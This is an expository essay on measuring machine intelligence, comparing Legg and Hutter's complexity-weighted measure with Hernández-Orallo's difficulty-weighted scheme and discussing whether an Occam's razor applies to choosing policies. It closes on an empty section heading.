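In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett (2024) argues that simple hypotheses do not generalise well because of their simplicity. Simplicity depends on how a hypothesis is written, whereas generalisation depends on what it allows and rules out. Bennett recommends choosing the weakest hypothesis that fits the known examples, meaning the one compatible with the most further possibilities. For instance, "take an umbrella when it rains" is weaker than "take a black umbrella when it rains".

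In Bennett's formal system, a statement is a collection of basic facts drawn from a vocabulary, and the simpler of two equivalent statements has fewer facts. If the vocabulary contains every possible fact, a single fact can express any statement. All hypotheses are then equally simple, though some are still weaker than others. Bennett had earlier proved that choosing the weakest hypothesis maximises the probability of generalising correctly. In experiments, this choice improved the rate of correct generalisation by 110% to 500% compared with choosing the simplest.

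Bennett argues that simple hypotheses often work because people design languages for particular purposes, and natural selection shapes organisms in a similar way. On this account, a useful language with a limited vocabulary expresses weak, widely applicable rules briefly, so simplicity is correlated with generalisation but doesn't cause it.

Bennett's optimality result assumes that all tasks in the formal system are equally probable. Legg and Hutter had faced a similar objection based on the No Free Lunch theorem, that no method outperforms any other when averaged uniformly over all problems. They replied that the theorem doesn't apply because their weights aren't uniform. The same reply works against Bennett's result, but it doesn't show that the world favours simple environments. The disagreement is about which distribution of tasks to assume, and Bennett's proof can't settle it because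 the proof already assumes one.

Bennett's objection also applies to difficulty. His hypotheses are policies, and he argues that a policy's length does not indicate how well it generalises. If he is right, we have no more reason to trust a short policy than a short description of the environment.

### Credit for a few simple environments

Hibbard objects in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* that Υ gives most of its credit for easy tasks, which is not how people judge human intelligence. For any ε > 0, the environments outside some finite set together contribute less than ε to an agent's score, while a single simple environment can contribute much more.

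Part of this objection applies to any weighted average over infinitely many environments. If the weights have a finite sum, a finite number of environments must hold nearly all of the weight. The universal prior is distinctive because it gives the most weight to the environments with the shortest descriptions.

Complex environments each have little weight, but there are so many that their combined weight can exceed that of a single simple environment. About 2^(C − K(C)) environments have complexity C, up to a constant factor, where K(C) is the complexity of the number C. Each has weight 2^−C, so together they weigh about 2^−K(C). With a standard code for numbers, and ignoring constants, all environments of 100 to 200 bits have a combined weight of about 0.02, while a single 10-bit environment has a weight of about 0.001. But an astronomical number of environments share the 0.02, and most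 of them are simpler environments with irregular details filled in. A particular hard task, such as chess, therefore still has almost no weight.

Legg and Hutter accept this for specialised skills such as Deep Blue's, which earn a low score. They also argue that an agent with a very high Υ must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. This is plausible near the top of the scale, but at lower scores a lucky first action in one simple environment can outweigh skill in a thousand complex ones.

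Hibbard also objects that Υ counts rewards from the first step, whereas people get time to learn before anyone judges their intelligence. Legg and Hutter think the measure should include how fast an agent learns. Their framework also includes environments that give no rewards at first, which leaves an agent time to learn, but Υ has no practice period that applies to every environment.

As an alternative, Hibbard proposes a game in which an agent predicts the next bit and the environment tries to produce the opposite. In the version for machines with limited memory, level m contains every environment with at most m internal states. An agent's intelligence is the highest level at which it eventually predicts every environment without error, and a second number records how long this takes. Success at higher levels now counts for more, and the agent has time to learn. But an agent scores zero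 if there is any one-state environment that it never learns to predict, however well it does in other environments.

### Weights that cannot change a ranking

The weights of some environments never affect which of two agents ranks higher. For any weights w, the difference between the scores of two policies is

Υ(π₁) − Υ(π₂) = Σ w(μ) · [V(π₁, μ) − V(π₂, μ)].

If all policies have the same value in an environment, its term in this sum is zero, and the environment adds the same constant to every agent's score. This constant is the environment's full weight if the reward is always the maximum, and zero if the reward is always zero. As Leike and Hutter observe, both kinds of environment are computable, so no agent can score exactly 0 or exactly 1.

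Suppose the environment that always gives the maximum reward has a weight of 0.25, and two agents score 0.40 and 0.30, of which 0.15 and 0.05 come from all other environments. If an examiner raises the weight to 0.5 and scales down the other weights so that all the weights still total 1, the scores become 0.60 and about 0.53. The gap shrinks, but the order stays the same. This environment can't affect AIXI's choice of actions either, because it adds the same amount to every policy's expected value.

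In Legg and Hutter's example of a complex but easy environment, every policy gets the same score, so the choice between weighting by complexity and weighting by difficulty can't change how agents rank. The choice matters in environments where policies' scores differ. Suppose an environment displays a fixed irregular picture of 1,000 bits and gives a reward only if the agent presses the left of two buttons. This environment is very easy, but an agent that always presses the right-hand button fails. Weighting by complexity makes that failure count for almost nothing, while a weighting that favoured easy environments could make it count heavily.

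## The case for weighting by difficulty

Weighting by difficulty comes from the C-test (C for comprehension), which Hernández-Orallo designed in the late 1990s, before universal intelligence was proposed. In the test, people continue series of letters. The difficulty h of a series is its Kt complexity, which counts the generating program's running time as well as its length. Hernández-Orallo gives three of the items in the 2014 note on generalising the test.

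| Difficulty | Series | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j, … | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x, … | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, … | d |

The series of difficulty 9 moves three letters forward each time. The series of difficulty 12 interleaves two simpler series. One (a, z, y, x) runs backwards through the alphabet, and the other (a, c, e, g) runs forwards in steps of two.

Any short series can be continued in infinitely many ways. For example, a polynomial can continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 58. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) explain in *Measuring universal intelligence* that the C-test used only series whose shortest rule had no exception-free rival of similar complexity. This also made the choice of reference machine less important, since a different machine would change the correct answer only if it made a rival rule much shorter.

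A person's score is

I(π) = Σ h^e · Hit(π, h),

where Hit(π, h) is the share of the series of difficulty h that the person continued correctly, and the sum runs over the levels of the test. With e = 0 every level counts equally, and with e = 1 a level of difficulty 14 counts twice as much as one of difficulty 7.

When Hernández-Orallo gave the test to people, their success fell as h rose, and their scores correlated highly with their results on a conventional IQ test. The published plot covers difficulties 7 to 14, which he apparently renumbers 1 to 8 in his later commentary. He notes there that the lowest and highest levels did little to distinguish people. A tester can therefore concentrate on the levels in between.

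Hernández-Orallo and Dowe don't regard the C-test as a universal test of intelligence. Sanghi and Dowe had already shown in *A computer program capable of passing IQ tests* (2003) that fairly simple, specialised programs could do reasonably well on some typical IQ tests. Continuing a series, as in the C-test, also requires no planning.

### When the task is also the solution

Legg and Hutter presented universal intelligence as the counterpart of the C-test for environments in which the agent acts instead of only observing. Hernández-Orallo disputes this. In a letter series, the program that generates the letters is both the task and its solution, because anyone who has the program can continue the series. Grading by the complexity of either therefore gives the same result. In an environment, the complexity of the task and the complexity of the solution can differ by any amount, so the C-test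 can be generalised in two ways. Hernández-Orallo argues that the complexity of the solution made the C-test's items hard, and that the proper generalisation should grade environments by D(μ), the length of the shortest acceptable policy.

This argument relies on treating the rule behind a series as its solution, but the answer to each item is only one letter. A program that prints "d" is about as short as one that prints "m", so both items would be trivial when measured by D, even though their C-test difficulties are 14 and 9. D measures the length of the shortest program that gives acceptable answers, regardless of how hard that program is to find, whereas C-test difficulty reflects what a person has to work out.

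In *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) give a further reason not to grade environments by their own complexity. Many complex environments contain intricate patterns that an agent's actions will never reach, so in practice the agent faces a simple world. They also note that an examiner who draws test environments from the universal prior would keep getting the same trivial worlds, because an environment with a one-bit program would come up half the time.

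### Three ways to choose an environment

Hernández-Orallo compares three schemes for choosing test environments:

- **Task first.** The examiner gives each environment a probability directly, for example 2^−K(μ). This is Legg and Hutter's method.
- **Difficulty first.** The examiner chooses a difficulty h and then an environment of that difficulty.
- **Policy first.** The examiner chooses a difficulty h, then a policy of length h, and then an environment that this policy solves.

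The difficulty-first scheme gives a policy the score

S(π) = Σ w(h) · S(π, h), where S(π, h) = Σ p(μ | h) · A(π, μ).

Here w(h) is the weight of level h, and p(μ | h) is the probability of choosing environment μ at that level. A(π, μ) is 1 if π is acceptable in μ and 0 otherwise. The level score S(π, h) is therefore the share of level h that the policy solves.

Grading by complexity fits the same pattern if the levels are values of K(μ) and rewards replace the pass mark. All environments at a level have the same weight, so the level's total weight depends on how many environments it contains, which depends on how programs are encoded. Suppose programs are written in 4-bit characters, and one of the 16 possible characters marks the end. Each extra character gives 15 times as many programs, each with a sixteenth of the weight, so the level's total weight falls by a sixteenth. With 12-bit characters,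 it falls by only 1/4,096. But it must keep falling, because the weights have a finite sum. Hernández-Orallo objects that an examiner would normally want hard problems to count at least as much as easy ones.

In the policy-first scheme, Hernández-Orallo gives all policies of length h the same probability, then chooses an environment μ that the policy solves, with probability proportional to 2^−K(μ). He rejects basing these probabilities on the length of the environment's description given the policy, because environments that are easy to describe from their solutions would then dominate.

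As he writes it, the policy-first formula gives an infinite total score to an agent that does nothing, if every level has equal weight. Every policy solves the environment that always gives the maximum reward, so that environment can appear at every level. If its complexity is 10 bits, the agent scores at least 2^−10 at every level, and the sum is infinite. The formula can be fixed by keeping only those environments for which the chosen policy is a shortest acceptable one.

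In 2014, Hernández-Orallo thought the extra step was worthwhile only as a practical way to build a test, by generating policies and environments and recording which policy solves which environment. Two years later, his *Is Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns (SLODR) Meaningful for Artificial Agents?* presented the same scheme as an alternative concept of general intelligence. Universal intelligence is "task-general", meaning it covers diverse tasks, whereas a "policy-general" measure covers diverse solutions.

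### Why an agent's score stops at its own length

The weights of infinitely many levels normally have to shrink, or the total could be infinite. But if D measures difficulty, the difficulty-first scheme can give every level a weight of 1.

Take a policy π whose program has L bits, and an environment μ with D(μ) > L. If π were acceptable in μ, the shortest acceptable policy would have at most L bits, so D(μ) would be at most L. This contradicts the assumption, so π is not acceptable in μ. An agent of length L therefore scores zero at every level above L. At each of the other levels it scores at most 1, so its total is

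S(1) + S(2) + … + S(L) ≤ L,

where S(h) is its score at level h.

The proof depends on the examiner using a pass mark and counting passes rather than adding up rewards. An agent that predicts the next bit of a sequence by flipping a coin is right half the time, however difficult the sequence is. If the examiner added up rewards, and such environments held a tenth of the weight at every level, this agent would gain 0.05 at each level and its total would grow without limit.

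The result also fails if Kt replaces D. A short policy can pass in an environment with a very high Kt by running for an extremely long time, as exhaustive search does in chess. Hernández-Orallo suggests limiting the running time, giving less weight to higher levels, or testing only a finite range of levels. If each attempt is limited to T steps, an L-bit policy can pass only in environments whose Kt is at most L + log₂ T, so it scores zero above that level. For example, a 200-bit policy limited to a trillion steps scores zero above level 240.

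For existing agents, Hernández-Orallo thinks a maximum difficulty of 200 bits would be more than enough. There are about 10^60 strings of that length, and an agent without prior knowledge could search only a tiny fraction of them.

### Why difficulty alone is not a prior

The difficulty-first scheme still needs a probability for each environment within a level. In the C-test, Hernández-Orallo could use a uniform distribution because each level contains finitely many series. But infinitely many environments share each value of D. For example, adding irregular displays that don't affect the rewards turns one environment with a 3-bit solution into infinitely many.

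No uniform distribution exists over infinitely many environments. Weighting each environment by 2^−D(μ) doesn't produce a distribution either, because infinitely many environments of difficulty 3 would each get a weight of 1/8, and the total would be infinite. The same is true of any rule that gives all environments of the same difficulty the same positive weight.

Hernández-Orallo therefore uses the universal prior within each level:

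p(μ | h) = 2^−K(μ) / ν(h),

where ν(h) is the sum of 2^−K(μ) over all environments of difficulty h. Dividing by ν(h) makes the probabilities at each level add up to 1. Complexity still determines how much an environment counts compared with others of the same difficulty. It no longer determines how much one level of difficulty counts compared with another.

### An example with three environments

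Suppose a test contains only three environments. One agent solves A and B, and another solves only C.

| Environment | K | D | Weight by complexity | Share of its difficulty level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 2^−10 | Almost 1 |
| B | 40 | 3 | 2^−40 | About 2^−30 |
| C | 15 | 15 | 2^−15 | 1 |

If environments are weighted by complexity, the agent that solves A and B scores 2^−10 + 2^−40, nearly all of it from A, and the agent that solves C scores 2^−15. The first score is about 32 times the second. If each difficulty level has a weight of 1, the agents tie, because the first gets the full point for level 3 and the second gets the full point for level 15. If each level's weight equals its difficulty, the first agent scores 3 and the second scores 15.

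If each difficulty level gets equal weight, an agent that solves only B would score about a billionth of a point. The environment with a 1,000-bit picture and two buttons, which is easy but complex, also counts for little. In both cases, simpler environments of the same difficulty take nearly all of the level's weight.

It is debatable whether the two agents should tie, since the one that solves C fails the easier environments. Hernández-Orallo plots two imaginary agents with the same total score across the difficulty levels, one better at easy environments and the other at hard ones. He thinks which agent is better depends on what the examiner is interested in. Reporting a score for each level shows where each agent does well, which a single total does not.

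The choice of difficulty can affect conclusions about whole populations. The psychologist Charles Spearman found that different mental tests had an average correlation of 0.78 in a group of low ability but only 0.47 in a group of normal ability, which suggested that general intelligence matters less among abler people. But the abler group may have found many of the problems too easy to require much thought. Hernández-Orallo's paper on Spearman's law describes an experiment by Fogarty and Stankov, who gave harder problems to the abler group and found higher correlations there. In Hernández-Orallo's own simulations with small programs in cellular automata, the correlations were also slightly higher among the abler agents.

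### The prototype tests of 2011

In 2011 Hernández-Orallo and colleagues built tests of general intelligence that graded environments by estimated complexity. Each environment is a small network of cells. Two agents, Good and Evil, move through it by repeating the same list of actions, and leave positive and negative rewards, respectively, in the cells they visit. The tested agent moves from cell to cell and collects the rewards it finds, which range from −1 to 1. Good and Evil behave the same except for the sign of their rewards, so an agent that moves at random averages zero.

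*Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011) compared Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of how valuable each action is in each state, with three simple agents over 10,000 steps per environment. The random agent moved at random. The follower moved to Good's cell if it was adjacent, and otherwise moved at random. The "oracle" knew where Good would go next. In an eight-cell example, the random agent averaged about 0, the follower just under 0.5, Q-learning about 0.63 and the oracle about 0.83.

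An environment's complexity was estimated as the compressed length of a description of the network and the action list, multiplied by the length of the list. Across 300 environments with three, six or nine cells, Q-learning's reward fell clearly as this estimate rose, while the rewards of the other three agents hardly changed.

The follower's result shows how complexity and difficulty can differ even in these small worlds. The follower uses the same short program in every environment, so for any pass mark it reaches, an environment's difficulty is at most the length of that program, however complex the action list is. With a higher pass mark, an agent may have to learn the list or have it built in, and then complexity can matter more.

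Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave a shorter test to 20 people from a university department and to Q-learning. Each test had seven environments, with three to nine cells and 20 to 80 steps, and each person took the same test as one run of Q-learning. The average length of Good and Evil's action lists equalled the number of cells. The interface used neutral symbols so people couldn't tell in advance which agent was Good.

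| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation of complexity with reward | −0.257 | −0.444 |

The difference in average reward was not statistically significant. Complexity, measured here as the compressed length of the action list alone, accounted for about 7% of the variation in people's rewards and 20% of the variation in Q-learning's rewards. Among environments of the same size, complexity correlated significantly with reward at all seven sizes for Q-learning but at only two for people.

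Complexity was a poor proxy for difficulty partly because the action list can contain detail that never affects the agent. If Good's next action isn't possible in its current cell, Good stays where it is, so a long and irregular list can produce simple movements. The complexity estimate was also crude, because the lists averaged only three to nine actions and compressing such a short list probably measures little more than its length.

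Insa-Cabrera and colleagues didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent and doubted that the test had measured the real difference between it and people. They suspected the universal prior was the cause, because it favours very simple patterns and leaves little room for rich interaction. In 2012 they added that the environments were simple enough for Q-learning's table to cover, and that people couldn't apply what they learned in one environment to the next.

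The comparison also favoured the algorithm, because the researchers had chosen its two settings from 400 combinations tried on environments of this kind. The tests are good evidence that complexity predicted success poorly, but they don't show that weighting by D would have separated people's scores from Q-learning's, because nobody measured D.

### Objections to weighting by difficulty

The tolerance ε affects scores as well as difficulties. If the pass mark is 0.8, an agent that earns 0.79 everywhere scores zero, while one that earns 0.81 everywhere passes every test. Hernández-Orallo's proposal to use the same threshold for all environments makes the measure definite but doesn't remove this jump in scores.

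The language used to write policies also matters, but equal weights across difficulty levels limit its effect. Suppose a change of language alters every environment's difficulty by at most 20 bits, and an agent solves everything up to level 100 and nothing above it. In the new language it still solves everything up to level 80 and nothing above level 120, so its score is between 80 and 120. Under the universal prior, a change of 20 bits can alter an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Hernández-Orallo therefore thinks the invariance theorem is more meaningful for program lengths than for the probabilities derived from them.

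He also considers a version of difficulty that doesn't depend on a single shortest policy:

D′(μ) = −½ log₂ Σ 2^(−2 · length of π),

where the sum runs over all acceptable policies. If only one policy is acceptable and it has k bits, D′ is k. Further acceptable policies lower D′, but never below (k − 1)/2. An agent of length L still scores zero above level L, because D′ is never greater than D.

A more serious objection is that the score still depends on the reference machine, through the distribution within each level. Even if the policy language stays the same, an examiner can choose a universal machine for K that puts nearly all the weight at each of the first 200 levels on a single environment. An agent that solves these 200 environments then scores almost 200, and one that fails them scores almost zero, regardless of what else either agent can do.

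Hernández-Orallo acknowledges this dependence but thinks it does less harm within a difficulty level. Worlds where everything or nothing succeeds lie at the ends of the difficulty scale, so they can't dominate the levels in between. On an ordinary machine, most of a level's weight goes to the simplest environments of that difficulty. He considers this desirable, as in a good game, where a few rules create a hard problem. The defence is reasonable if the examiner chooses the machine in good faith, which Legg and Hutter also have to assume.

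Nobody can compute D in general, and the difficulty-first scheme needs K as well. The developers of AIQ, a test that runs randomly sampled environment programs, note that finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program for the C-test took more than two trillion program runs. Hernández-Orallo replies that test designers can do this work in advance. Psychologists likewise spend most of their effort preparing good questions, and discard those of doubtful difficulty, so that the test itself can be short. Exhaustive search is easy in a small enough language. The six-instruction language of his cellular-automaton experiments, for example, has only about 1.7 million eight-instruction programs. But a difficulty found in such a language may not be close to D in a language that can express every policy.

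Equal weights for all levels of D can reward stored knowledge over the ability to learn. A learning program of 500 bits can't score more than 500, however many complex environments it learns to handle, because the difficulty of those environments can't exceed its own length. A much longer program with many built-in solutions could score far more.

### Chollet's generalisation difficulty

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a kind of difficulty that takes learning into account. Let S be the shortest program that reaches a required level of skill when the agent is tested, and T the shortest program that performs optimally in the situations the agent was trained on. In the notation used here, the generalisation difficulty is

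K(S | T) / K(S),

where K(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given T. It is the fraction of the solution that the training solution doesn't supply.

Suppose one task needs a 200-bit solution and the training solution leaves 150 of those bits to find, so the task's generalisation difficulty is 0.75. Another task needs a 20,000-bit solution with 1,000 bits left to find, so its generalisation difficulty is 0.05. The second task is a hundred times as difficult as the first by D, but much less difficult by Chollet's measure.

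Chollet then compares an agent's success, weighted by generalisation difficulty, with the relevant knowledge built into it and the experience it received. An agent with a large store of ready-made solutions gets little credit for using them. This addresses the problem of stored knowledge, but the examiner must know what the agent started with and what it was trained on, which D doesn't require. Like D, Chollet's measure grades the solution instead of the environment, requires a threshold of success, depends on a programming language and is uncomputable. It doesn't supply a universal prior over tasks either, so the examiner must choose the range of tasks and their weights.

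### Difficulty scales in AI evaluation

Evaluators in 2025 and 2026 used difficulty scales that don't require finding a shortest program. The research organisation METR grades tasks by how long they take human experts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) plots a model's success rate against the logarithm of this time and fits a curve. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

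*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which Hernández-Orallo co-wrote, uses 18 scales for different demands, such as reasoning and specialised knowledge. A language model rates each test question on every scale using written guidelines. A system's ability on a scale is again the level at which it would succeed half the time.

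These 50% points are closely related to scores that weight all difficulty levels equally. If an agent's success rate falls from 1 to 0 symmetrically around level 12, its success rates over all levels add up to about 12. However, METR's scale is based on human working time rather than D, so a task that people find laborious can rank high even if a very short program solves it.

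## Whether Occam's razor applies to solutions

An examiner who weights every level of difficulty equally rewards agents for mastering long policies. Whether an agent should prefer short policies is a separate question. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether there is an "instrumental" Occam's razor that favors simple policies as the ordinary razor favors simple hypotheses, and what could justify it. Demski finds the advice to keep one's rules simple very plausible, but doubts that the usual argument for the razor applies to policies.

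### Scarce probabilities and plentiful values

The usual argument starts from the fact that probabilities must sum to one. If an agent raises the probability of one of a hundred rival hypotheses to 0.9, the other 99 have to share the remaining 0.1. The most efficient code describes a hypothesis of probability p in about log₂(1/p) bits, so the number of short codes is also limited, and they should go to the most probable hypotheses.

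Unlike probabilities, the values of different policies don't have to sum to one. A hundred policies can all have a value of 0.9, and learning that one of them is better than expected doesn't require lowering the values of the others. A policy's expected reward is also the same whether someone writes it as a short rule or as a huge table of histories and actions.

Even for hypotheses, the sum-to-one argument supports only a weak form of Occam's razor. *Against Occam's Razor* points out that the argument works for any numbering of the hypotheses, even one that puts a few thousand very complicated hypotheses first. The argument shows that an agent must concentrate its beliefs on some hypotheses, but these need not be simple. An agent doesn't have to concentrate its values at all, so a preference for short policies needs a separate justification.

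### Simplicity inherited from beliefs

Kosoy derives simple policies from simple beliefs. If an agent uses Thompson sampling and its prior favours simple environments, it will probably sample a simple environment and follow a policy whose description is at most a constant longer than the environment's.

This explains why such an agent's policies are often short, but the agent is still indifferent between two policies with the same expected reward, whatever their lengths. A short solution also does not increase an environment's prior weight, so an environment with a 10,000-bit description has negligible weight even if its solution is only 12 bits long.

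Kosoy has a second suggestion that goes from policies to hypotheses. Actor-critic algorithms learn a policy π together with a value function V, an estimate of future reward from each state. One can interpret the pair as a partial claim about the environment:

V(s) ≤ (1 − γ) R(s) + γ E[V(s′)].

Here R(s) is the reward in state s, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over the possible next states s′ when the agent follows π. If the inequality holds in every state, applying it repeatedly shows that π earns at least V(s) from s onwards. The claim doesn't describe the rest of the environment, so it can be much shorter than a full description. In the environment with a 1,000-bit picture and two buttons, "pressing the left button always earns the full reward" is a short claim, while every complete hypothesis has to account for the picture.

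A prior that favours short claims of this kind also favours short policies, but like the ordinary razor, it ranks statements that can be true or false. "Pressing the right button always earns the full reward" is just as short and has about the same probability until the agent presses the button and sees the reward.

### Planning as inference

Steve Byrnes, who also answered Demski, proposes that an agent treat its own actions as random variables, like everything else in its world model, and then condition on things going well. The preference for simple policies then becomes a special case of the ordinary Occam's razor. Demski agrees that this follows but has seen no compelling argument for planning this way, and thinks the resulting bias towards simple policies looks more like a flaw than a benefit.

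A small calculation supports Demski. Give each policy a prior probability of 2^−(length of π) and condition on success in one attempt. By Bayes' rule,

P(π | success) ∝ 2^−(length of π) · V(π),

where V(π) is the policy's chance of success. Suppose a 10-bit policy succeeds 60% of the time and a 20-bit policy 90% of the time. The worse policy then comes out ahead by about 683 to 1. Both success rates are known, so the penalty on length corrects no error and simply costs reward.

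Conditioning on success in N independent attempts weakens the penalty, because it replaces V(π) with V(π)^N. In this example, the better policy overtakes the other at N = 18. As N grows, the choice approaches the policy with the highest value, and the prior only breaks ties.

Byrnes replies that any agent that plans ahead has to include its own actions in its world model. Treating them like other variables lets the agent plan with everything the model already provides, such as analogies and hierarchies of concepts. Byrnes thinks this works well in practice. This is a reason to plan by inference, but any reasonable prior over actions would work. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* leaves open a similar alternative for AIXI, in which the agent's actions are also random variables with a universal distribution.

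### How far to trust a good score

So far the agent has known how good each policy is. Usually it has only an estimate from a limited number of attempts, and another answer to Demski depends on this limitation. An algorithm that picks the policy with the best estimated value is like a statistician who picks the model that best fits the training data. With enough candidates, some will look good by luck. If a million policies each have a 50% chance of winning each round of a gamble, about one of them will have a perfect record after 20 rounds.

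More computing power doesn't solve this problem. In *Preferring Simplicity*, Gilboa and Samuelson (2009) study a game in which Fate chooses the process that generates the data and agents try to infer it. The agents have unlimited memory and computation, yet those without a preference for simple theories overfit the data and fail to learn effectively.

For policies, the effect of length can be made exact. Suppose each policy plays n independent episodes, with scores between 0 and 1, and V̂(π) is its average score. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy satisfies

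|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ √( (L ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ),

where L is that policy's own length in bits.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, by which the average score of a policy chosen in advance differs from the true value by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−2nt²). If t is the right-hand side of the bound, this limit equals δ · 2^−L. Because no valid program is the beginning of another, the values of 2^−L for all policies add up to at most 1. The probability that the bound fails for at least one policy is therefore at most δ.

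This partly answers Demski's point about scarcity. Policies' values don't have to sum to a fixed total, but the agent's total risk of being misled, δ, is limited, and a policy with a long code gets a smaller share of it. To be as certain about a long policy as about a short one, the agent has to allow a wider margin or collect more data.

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.09 for a policy of 20 bits and 0.27 for one of 200 bits. Suppose the short policy averages 0.70 in the tests and the long one 0.85. The agent can be confident that the short policy is worth at least 0.61 and the long one at least 0.58, so a cautious agent picks the short one. This preference for simplicity fades as evidence accumulates. After 10,000 episodes with the same averages, the lower bounds are 0.67 and 0.77, so the agent picks the long policy.

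The bound implies that the scores of short policies are more reliable, not that the policies are good. The proof would still work if someone assigned the shortest codes to the most convoluted policies, as long as they fixed the code before seeing the results. The bound therefore justifies favouring a small set of policies chosen in advance, and simplicity is one way to choose it. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* makes a similar distinction about learning theory in general. Such results may show how the razor is useful, but they are unlikely to settle whether the world itself is simple.

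### What the bound assumes about the data

The episodes must be independent and come from the same environment, so the agent needs a way to start again after each attempt. Legg and Hutter's framework has no resets. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, the agent gets only one episode, and the bound guarantees almost nothing.

Testing every candidate is also expensive. *Closing the Log Gap* (2026) includes a procedure for choosing among m candidate policies, each of which plays

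M = 9H² ln(4m/δ) / (2ε²)

fresh episodes, where H is the highest possible reward in an episode. With high probability every estimate is then within ε/3 of the truth, so the candidate with the best average is at most 2ε/3 worse than the best one. M grows only with the logarithm of m. For all policies of up to L bits, m is at most 2^L, so M grows in proportion to L, as the number of episodes does in the bound above. But the total number of episodes is m times M. With H = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and the roughly one million policies of up to 20 bits, each policy needs about 8,200 episodes, and all of them together need more than eight billion.

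A predictor avoids this multiplication because its guesses don't change the sequence, so one record is enough to test every predictor. But a record of one policy's actions usually doesn't show what another policy would have earned. If the record comes from random choices between two actions over 20 steps, only about one episode in a million matches what a given deterministic policy would have done. A simulator that can replay the same chance events for each policy solves this problem, but few real environments have one.

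Imitation is another exception, since the policy only has to predict what an expert would do. *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training* (2026) proves a bound for this case. Somebody fixes a set of policies that takes at most C bits to index, and the learner picks one using n independent samples of expert behaviour. In the worst case, its expected loss exceeds the lowest that the set can guarantee by at most

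2M √( (C ln 2 + ln 2) / 2n ),

where M here is the largest possible loss on one prediction. All candidates can share the same samples. However, the loss measures how improbable the policy considered the expert's actions, and a policy that predicts most of them well can still earn little reward if it fails at a critical moment.

### Is there a razor without prediction?

The imitation result fits the sceptics' view that simplicity helps only where an agent predicts something. Demski had assumed that machine-learning practitioners penalise complexity the same way whether a network predicts or acts. A commenter whom Daniel Filan had asked to check this assumption disagreed, and Demski accepted the correction. Leading algorithms such as PPO and SAC instead give a bonus for entropy, or randomness in the choice of actions, which encourages varied behaviour but doesn't make the policy internally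 simple. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network weights, is also common in reinforcement learning, but the commenter's examples are networks that predict values or the results of a search. The commenter thinks an agent needs a simple rule for predicting reward from its actions, but doesn't need a simple rule for producing those actions.

Experiments suggest that the sceptics are at least partly wrong about practice. Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization*, tried six kinds of regularisation with four algorithms on nine simulated robot tasks. They tested the agents only in their training environments. A method counted as an improvement if its average over five runs, minus one standard deviation, was above both the unregularised average and a minimum score.

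| Method, applied to the policy network | Improved, easy tasks | Improved, hard tasks | Clearly hurt, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty | 25% | 67% | 0% |
| Entropy bonus | 17% | 58% | 0% |
| L1 penalty | 17% | 58% | 3% |
| Dropout | 33% | 33% | 44% |
| Batch normalisation | 8% | 17% | 67% |

Liu and colleagues also found that regularising only the policy network typically worked best, and that regularising the value network, which makes predictions, usually didn't help. If simplicity mattered only for prediction, one would expect the opposite.

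The results fit the argument from noisy estimates, since these algorithms improve a policy using a limited sample of its returns. They are weaker evidence for preferring short programs. A network with small weights can still need a very long description, and the penalty may help by making training more stable. Liu and colleagues also tuned the strength of each method, so their figures show what regularisation can achieve when its strength is well chosen.

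The sceptical commenter allows for one exception: other agents may need to understand or predict a policy. Another commenter gives the example of laws and promises. A complicated rule has a longer boundary between what it permits and what it forbids, which leaves more unclear cases for others to exploit. In such environments, simplicity increases the reward by changing how others behave. Ordinary expected reward already accounts for this if the environment includes agents that react to the policy.

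### The cost of searching for a policy

Even with perfect tests, an agent has to try policies in some order. Charlie Steiner argues that this makes choosing a policy much like choosing a hypothesis. No uniform distribution covers all programs, but simplicity provides a way to rank them. Another answer to Demski is that people can rarely solve problems that have no simple solution. Assuming that a simple solution exists helps if the assumption is true and does no harm if it is false, just as it makes sense to look for a lost key under the lamppost if you could not find it anywhere else.

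The assumption can slow an agent down. An agent that first tries all policies of up to 30 bits may use a billion trials on a problem that another method would have solved sooner. If it divides its trials equally between the two methods, it takes at most twice as long as the faster one would alone. Methods that don't search by length can also find very long policies. For example, training a neural network adjusts millions of weights at once, guided by small improvements in the score. The lamppost argument is therefore strongest when almost-right policies score no better than hopeless ones.

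Searching policies in order of length takes at most about 2^D trials to find an acceptable one, where D is the environment's difficulty. This bound doesn't depend on the environment's complexity K, whereas a Solomonoff predictor's errors grow in proportion to K and don't depend on D.

| Environment | Trials in a search by policy length | Prediction errors |
|---|---|---|
| K = 10,000, D = 12 | About 4,000 | On the order of 10,000 |
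| K = 40, D = 40 | About 1,000,000,000,000 | On the order of 40 |

In the first environment, a few thousand attempts would find a good policy without a model, so modelling everything is wasteful. In the second, blind search is hopeless, while the predictor needs very little evidence. On these numbers, policy search does better only when D is below about log₂ K, which means the solution must be exponentially shorter than the environment's description. For an environment of 10,000 bits, the threshold is about 13 bits.

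The two columns count different things, so the exact crossover means little. A trial is a whole episode, and chance can make one episode misleading. To estimate the values of all policies of up to 12 bits to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, the agent needs about 600 episodes per policy, or about 2.5 million in total. A prediction error is a single wrong guess, possibly about a detail that doesn't affect reward. The predictor's advantage in the second row also assumes unlimited computing power, whereas a search with a time limit on each policy only has to run programs.

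### A lock with a hidden password

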